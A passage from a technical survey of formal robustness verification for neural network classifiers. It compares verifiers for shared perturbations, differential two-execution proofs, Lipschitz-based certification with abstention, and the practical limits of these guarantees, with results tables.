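| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 5/255 | 51.6% | 53.8% | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, SABR | 2/255 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CITRUS | 2/255 | 78.8% | 79.2% | 79.6% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI, 2.5 million parameters | 2/255 | 54.8% | 61.2% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.07 | 60.6% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
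| MNIST, DiffAI | 0.13 | 58.4% | 76.6% | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| MNIST, SABR | 0.15 | 45.8% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, CITRUS | 0.15 | 44.6% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

α,β-CROWN beats RACoon on every network, although it ignores the shared perturbation. Branching improves separate local proofs so much that they guarantee more than joint bounds without branching, at the cost of a longer search. Compared with the best separate verifier for each network, RABBit adds 2.9 points on average, or between one and two images out of 50. That is the fairest measure of what relating the executions contributes here, and it is much smaller than RABBit's lead over RACoon.

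The percentages cover only images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation. The small CIFAR-10 network with DiffAI training correctly classifies 45.9% of clean test images, so its guarantee of 59.8% applies only to those images.

Used alone, the two searches give results within 0.8 points of each other. RABBit remains incomplete because it examines only some of the groups and relies on linear bounds. Fukuda and colleagues criticise it for splitting units in single executions instead of differences between executions, but they tested their alternative, SABRE, on pairs of nearby inputs, not on shared perturbations. When inputs share a perturbation, splitting on the sign of a difference could help only from the second hidden layer onwards, because the signs of the differences in the first layer are already known.

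### From k inputs to a whole distribution

Users usually want a guarantee for future inputs rather than for 50 particular images. For a distribution of inputs, Xu and Singh define this guarantee as the smallest γ such that no single permitted perturbation changes the label of more than a fraction γ of the inputs. A verifier cannot compute this γ directly, but it can verify a random sample of k inputs.

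The expected worst-case accuracy never falls as the sample grows. For any perturbation p, the accuracy on k inputs is the average of the accuracies on the k smaller samples that each leave out one input. An attacker could choose a different perturbation for each smaller sample but only one for the full sample, so the worst-case accuracy on the full sample is at least the average of the worst-case accuracies on the smaller ones. Suresh and colleagues also found that the accuracy they could verify increased with k.

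To extend the result from the sample to the distribution, Banerjee and Singh subtract a margin for sampling error, using a theorem by Zeng and colleagues. At k = 20, the margin is 27.5 percentage points. For a small MNIST network with IBP training, this reduces RACoon's 89% on the sample to an estimate of 61.5% for the distribution. With k = 50, the estimate rises to 69.8%.

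## When does a two-execution proof serve local robustness better than a one-execution proof?

For local robustness at one fixed input, a second copy of the network cannot improve the proof, because every value in that copy is a constant. The second copy helps when one proof has to cover many inputs. A bound on the difference between two runs holds for any two inputs in the region, so a verifier can prove it once and reuse it.

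### One fixed input

Suppose a verifier runs a differential analysis with the second input fixed at the reference input x₀. Each ReLU unit in the second copy of the network then has a known input z₀. If the same unit's input z in the first copy has the range [l, u], the difference d = z − z₀ has the range [l − z₀, u − z₀]. The output difference is D = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z₀). Plotting D against d gives the graph of ReLU, shifted so that the point (z₀, ReLU(z₀)) lies at the origin.

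For an unstable unit, the smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle. Its upper side joins the two ends of the graph, and its lower sides follow the graph. Moving the graph moves the triangle but doesn't shrink it, and weighted sums only add constants. An analysis based on these triangles therefore gives the same result with or without the second copy. Some verifiers keep only one line below the graph, but the second copy doesn't improve that line either, because the highest line of slope α that stays below an unstable ReLU is α·z, which α-CROWN already uses.

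A rule that looks only at the range of d can even lose precision. Let z₀ be 1 and let d lie in [−0.5, 0.5]. Then z lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the unit is stable and D = d exactly. The difference rule sees only that d can have either sign, and gives

```
0.5·d − 0.25  ≤  D  ≤  0.5·d + 0.25
```

At d = 0 the two runs agree, yet the rule still allows their outputs to differ by 0.25.

This loss can make a proof fail. In the two-unit network at (0.65, 0.3) with ε = 0.1, the ordinary local analysis finds both units stable and proves that s is at least 1.1. The difference rule, used alone, limits the change in s only to 0.3, so s could fall from 1.3 to 1.0. The proof fails because that would tie with label B.

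The neuron ranges that RaVeN uses to set D to 0 can also show that both inputs are positive, in which case D = d. With these corrections the analysis can recover the one-copy result, but with more computation. The published tests of TwoSafe and SABRE contain only problems in which both inputs vary, so they do not measure how much precision these methods would lose if one input were fixed.

A second run can still help verify robustness around a single input if it varies with the first. Athavale and colleagues describe QEBVerif, a tool that compares a network with its quantised version, which stores numbers with fewer bits. The same variable input determines both runs. If a local proof shows that the original network's margins stay above 0.5 throughout a ball, and a differential proof shows that quantisation changes no margin by more than 0.3 there, the quantised network is robust on the same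 ball.

### One bound for many inputs

The interval-based differential analysis proves that s changes by at most 0.4 between any two inputs in the unit square within 0.1 of each other. Label B's score is fixed at 1, so the margin also changes by at most 0.4. Every input with a margin above 0.4 is therefore locally robust within the square. The input (0.8, 0.3) has s = 1.6 and a margin of 0.6, so running the network on it once is enough to certify it. The input (0.65, 0.3) has s = 1.3 and a margin of 0.3, so the bound cannot certify it, although a local proof can.

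How many inputs pass the test depends on the precision of the bound. The shares below are fractions of the unit square's area:

| Proven limit on the change in s | How the verifier obtains it | Share of inputs certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | separate zonotopes, subtracted | 0% |
| 0.4 | difference bounds as intervals | 48% |
| 0.3 | difference bounds as linear expressions | 59.5% |
| 0.2 | exact maximum | 72% |

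Apart from ties, 72% is also the share of inputs that are locally robust, so the exact bound misses none of them. This network is unusually favourable because s can change equally fast almost everywhere. In most networks, s is steeper in some regions than in others. The steepest region sets the bound for the whole input space, so inputs in flatter regions need a larger margin than their surroundings require.

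The two kinds of proof also work well together. With the limit of 0.4, the margin test immediately settles 48% of the square. A local verifier then has to check only the rest, where it can certify another 24% of the square.

Whether the reusable proof saves time depends on how long it takes and on the number of inputs. TwoSafe took 6,742 seconds to prove the asymmetric condition for ACAS Xu at τ = 0.7. If a local proof took one second, the TwoSafe proof would save time only after 6,742 inputs with confidence above 0.7. Its proofs for HAR took as little as 1.4 seconds and would save time after very few inputs.

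Some applications leave no time to run a verifier on each input. According to Athavale and colleagues, the LHC network classifies particles in real time on special hardware at CERN, and HAR networks run on wearable devices with little memory and power. Such devices can compare a confidence with a threshold but cannot run a branch-and-bound search for every input.

### What the two confidence conditions guarantee in use

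Under the asymmetric condition, each input with confidence above τ is locally robust with tolerance ε, provided that its neighbours also lie in the verified region. After the proof, the system runs the network once on each new input and checks whether the confidence exceeds τ.

The guarantee also covers an input that somebody has already altered. Suppose the system receives x′, and the unaltered input x was within ε of it. If the confidence at x′ is above τ, then x has the same label, whatever the confidence at x is.

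The symmetric condition applies only when the predictions for both inputs have confidence above τ. If it holds, a system that rejects all predictions at or below τ will never accept different labels for two inputs within ε of each other. But a confident prediction doesn't certify local robustness, because a nearby input could still get a different label with confidence at or below τ.

A classifier can satisfy the symmetric condition and still be open to attack. The earlier classifier, which has one input x and gives one label score x and the other score 0, satisfies the condition for τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. At x = −0.4, the second label wins with confidence 0.60, so the system rejects the prediction. An attacker can move the input to 1.1, where the first label wins with confidence just above 0.75 and the system accepts it.

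The dog picture described earlier is the opposite case, because the perturbation leads to a rejection. The symmetric condition is therefore adequate when clean inputs normally receive high confidence, and weaker when many do not.

### Lipschitz bounds and abstention

A Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change per unit of distance between any two inputs. Because the limit relates two inputs, Athavale and colleagues gave it in 2024 as an example of a hyperproperty. Lipschitz-based certification is therefore a two-execution method, although it doesn't need a second copy of the network.

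The certifiers discussed here mostly use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all coordinates. For each layer they compute the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so the output changes by at most the product of these norms times the change in the input. In the two-unit network, both layers have norm √2, so the product is 2. This bound is exact, because s = 2x₁ wherever x₁ exceeds x₂.

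With coordinate-wise distance, the corresponding layer product is 4, although s can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. For ε = 0.1, the product gives a limit of 0.4, the same as the interval analysis. Leino and colleagues also found the layer product loose for coordinate-wise distance, and focused on Euclidean distance.

Their method, GloRo, turns the constants into a rule for when the classifier should answer. Let j be the predicted label, yᵢ the score of label i, and Kᵢ a Lipschitz constant for that score. GloRo gives the abstention output ⊥ a score of its own:

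```
y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of  yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε
```

The sum assumes the worst case, in which the predicted label's score falls and a competitor's rises, both as fast as possible. If yⱼ is still larger than y⊥, no perturbation of size ε can change the label. In the two-unit network with a Euclidean ε of 0.1, the classifier answers A only when s exceeds 1.2. It answers at (0.65, 0.3) and abstains at (0.55, 0.3), where s = 1.1.

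Every answered input is therefore locally robust with tolerance ε. Leino and colleagues prove that the classifier can use ε/2 in the formula if it only has to avoid giving different answers to two inputs within ε of each other. This halves the required margin, so the two-unit network can answer A when s exceeds 1.1. The choice between ε and ε/2 resembles the one between the asymmetric and symmetric confidence conditions.

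A GloRo classifier always satisfies its global robustness condition because it is built to abstain, although a bad network will abstain too often. A confidence condition, by contrast, may be false for a given network. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness as a security guarantee, describes the result of abstention as a gap between the regions of different labels instead of an infinitely thin boundary.

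The method needs a network trained for it. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the layer product computed by Leino and colleagues exceeded ten million, so even a small ε would have required a margin above a million. They therefore trained their networks to treat ⊥ as a wrong answer, which penalises unnecessary steepness and reduced the product to 15.8. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set then took 0.4 seconds, compared with 2,516 seconds for a method that runs a separate optimisation for each image.

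Leino and colleagues also prove that a global constant need not certify fewer points than local ones. If one classifier can certify a finite set of points with a different constant around each, another classifier exists that gives those points the same labels and certifies them all with a single constant. The second classifier's score grows steadily with distance from the decision boundary. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

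### Networks built around a known constant

Later work builds the constant into the network instead of measuring it after training. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of such designs. Most use layers that never increase Euclidean distance, so that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1. The certificate for an input is then

```
certified radius = margin / (L·√2)
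```

The factor √2 allows for two scores that move in opposite directions. The radius comes from the input's margin, so one forward pass gives a guarantee without a preset ε. A TwoSafe proof applies to only one ε and one region, but differential analysis can use the ranges of individual neurons to rule out changes that cannot occur in that region. It also works on existing networks whose layer product is too large to be useful.

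Orthogonal matrices, which preserve every distance, keep the layer product from becoming much larger than the network's actual constant. They are expensive to maintain during training. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduced this cost by updating the matrices directly within the set of orthogonal matrices, and replaced convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. The table compares certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network both labels correctly and certifies. All results are for CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean radius of 36/255:

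| Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GloRo, 2021 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| BRONet, 2025, 68 million parameters | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt, 2026, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% |

The last row uses additional training images from a generative model, so the gain does not come entirely from the larger network. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters certifies 41.2% of images at the same radius and correctly labels 57.0% of unperturbed images. A separately trained network of the same size certifies 22.4% at radius 1.

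These radii allow much less change than the coordinate-wise limits elsewhere in the literature, though they look larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each changes by 2/255, the Euclidean distance is √3072 · 2/255, or about 111/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, reports a certified accuracy of 42.5% at a radius of 108/255, slightly too small to cover a coordinate-wise change of 2/255. For that change, the same comparison lists 62.6% with SABR training. BRONet remained 68.8% accurate under an attack with the same coordinate-wise limit, so its true robustness may be well above what the Euclidean certificate can prove. Methods designed for coordinate-wise guarantees are still the better choice for users who need them.

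Architecture is another restriction. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies parts of the input together. Modified versions exist, but they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Empty guarantees

TwoSafe's check for vacuous proofs found no confident input for ACAS Xu, but a one-execution query could search more thoroughly. With five labels and τ = 0.99, confidence can exceed the threshold only if the winning score leads every other by more than 4.60, and it always does if the lead is above 5.98. A verifier can search the region for an input with a lead above 5.98. Finding one shows that the guarantee covers at least one input, while proving that no lead exceeds 4.60 shows that it covers none.

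The practical value depends on the share of realistic test inputs above τ, which takes only one forward pass per input to measure. The TwoSafe results don't include this share, so they show how strong the conditions are but not how often a user would benefit from them. Certified accuracy is more informative because a network that abstains on every input scores zero.

### High confidence and wrong answers

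The softmax confidence of a prediction need not match its chance of being correct. A network is calibrated if, among predictions with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. The proofs don't assume calibration, so they remain valid for a badly calibrated network. But if such a network is used in a system that accepts every prediction with confidence above 0.9, the system may accept many more errors than its designers expect.

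A stable prediction can also be wrong, as Brau and colleagues stress. If a network labels an image of a lorry as a bird with 95% confidence, the asymmetric condition guarantees that the network also labels every image within ε of it as a bird.

A proof about margins remains valid after recalibration. A common recalibration method divides all scores by a constant, which leaves the labels unchanged. With two labels, dividing by 2 turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.75, so a guarantee for τ = 0.9 becomes the same guarantee for τ = 0.75. Keeping the threshold at 0.9 is also sound, but it covers fewer inputs. Calibration is an average over ordinary data and gives no assurance about inputs chosen by an attacker.

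### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so a neighbour that keeps its label by a tiny margin in the proof could lose it to rounding on a particular machine. TwoSafe's Isabelle proofs cover the mathematics of encoding and splitting the inputs, but not the Julia program that carries out the analysis or the numerical solver it calls.

If the rounding error has a known bound, a large enough margin guarantees that rounding won't change the label between neighbouring inputs. Suppose rounding changes each score by at most ρ, and the exact margin changes by at most B between neighbouring inputs. A margin is the difference between two scores, so rounding can change it by up to 2ρ at each input. A computed margin above B + 4ρ at one input therefore guarantees the same computed label at its neighbours. Proving a bound ρ for the actual hardware and order of operations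 is difficult.

Lipschitz certificates also depend on calculating the constant correctly. The usual algorithm for spectral norms, the power method, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can produce a certified radius that is too large. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) criticises the GloRo calculation as not guaranteed to be sound and replaces it with bounds from a program written in Dafny, a language that supports machine-checked proofs about programs. The program computes the bounds once, after training, and reuses them for every output.

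Hu and colleagues have a related problem during training, where their matrices gradually stop being exactly orthogonal because they approximate a matrix operation with a few terms of a series. After each pass through the training data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Small remaining errors multiply with depth. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1% more than assumed, the network's true Lipschitz constant could be 3% larger than the certificate allows for.

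LipNeXt also trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. This speeds up training and doesn't by itself affect a certificate computed later with greater precision. But if the deployed network also ran in bfloat16, the required margin would have to account for its rounding errors.

### Choosing a method

The table matches each task to a suitable method and gives the largest scale among the results described here. The scales are not directly comparable because they come from different tasks, distance measures and perturbation sizes, and some of the networks were trained to be easy to certify. For example, the 138-million-parameter result includes instances that change only one pixel, while the 500-unit result covers every pair of close inputs in a 561-dimensional box.

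| Task | Suitable method | What it proves | Largest published scale among these results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | linear bounds with branch and bound, on one copy | every input within ε has the reference label | VGG-16 on ImageNet, 138 million parameters |
| Many inputs, with a network trained for the purpose | Lipschitz certificate from the margin | a separate safe radius for each input | LipNeXt on ImageNet, 2 billion parameters |
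| A whole region, with an existing ReLU network | differential analysis with a confidence threshold | all pairs within ε satisfy the chosen condition; the asymmetric one also certifies each confident input | HAR, 500 ReLU units and 561 inputs |
| Several inputs under a shared perturbation | joint bounds, with branching if time allows | a minimum accuracy under the worst single perturbation | CIFAR-10 network with 2.5 million parameters, 50 images at a time |
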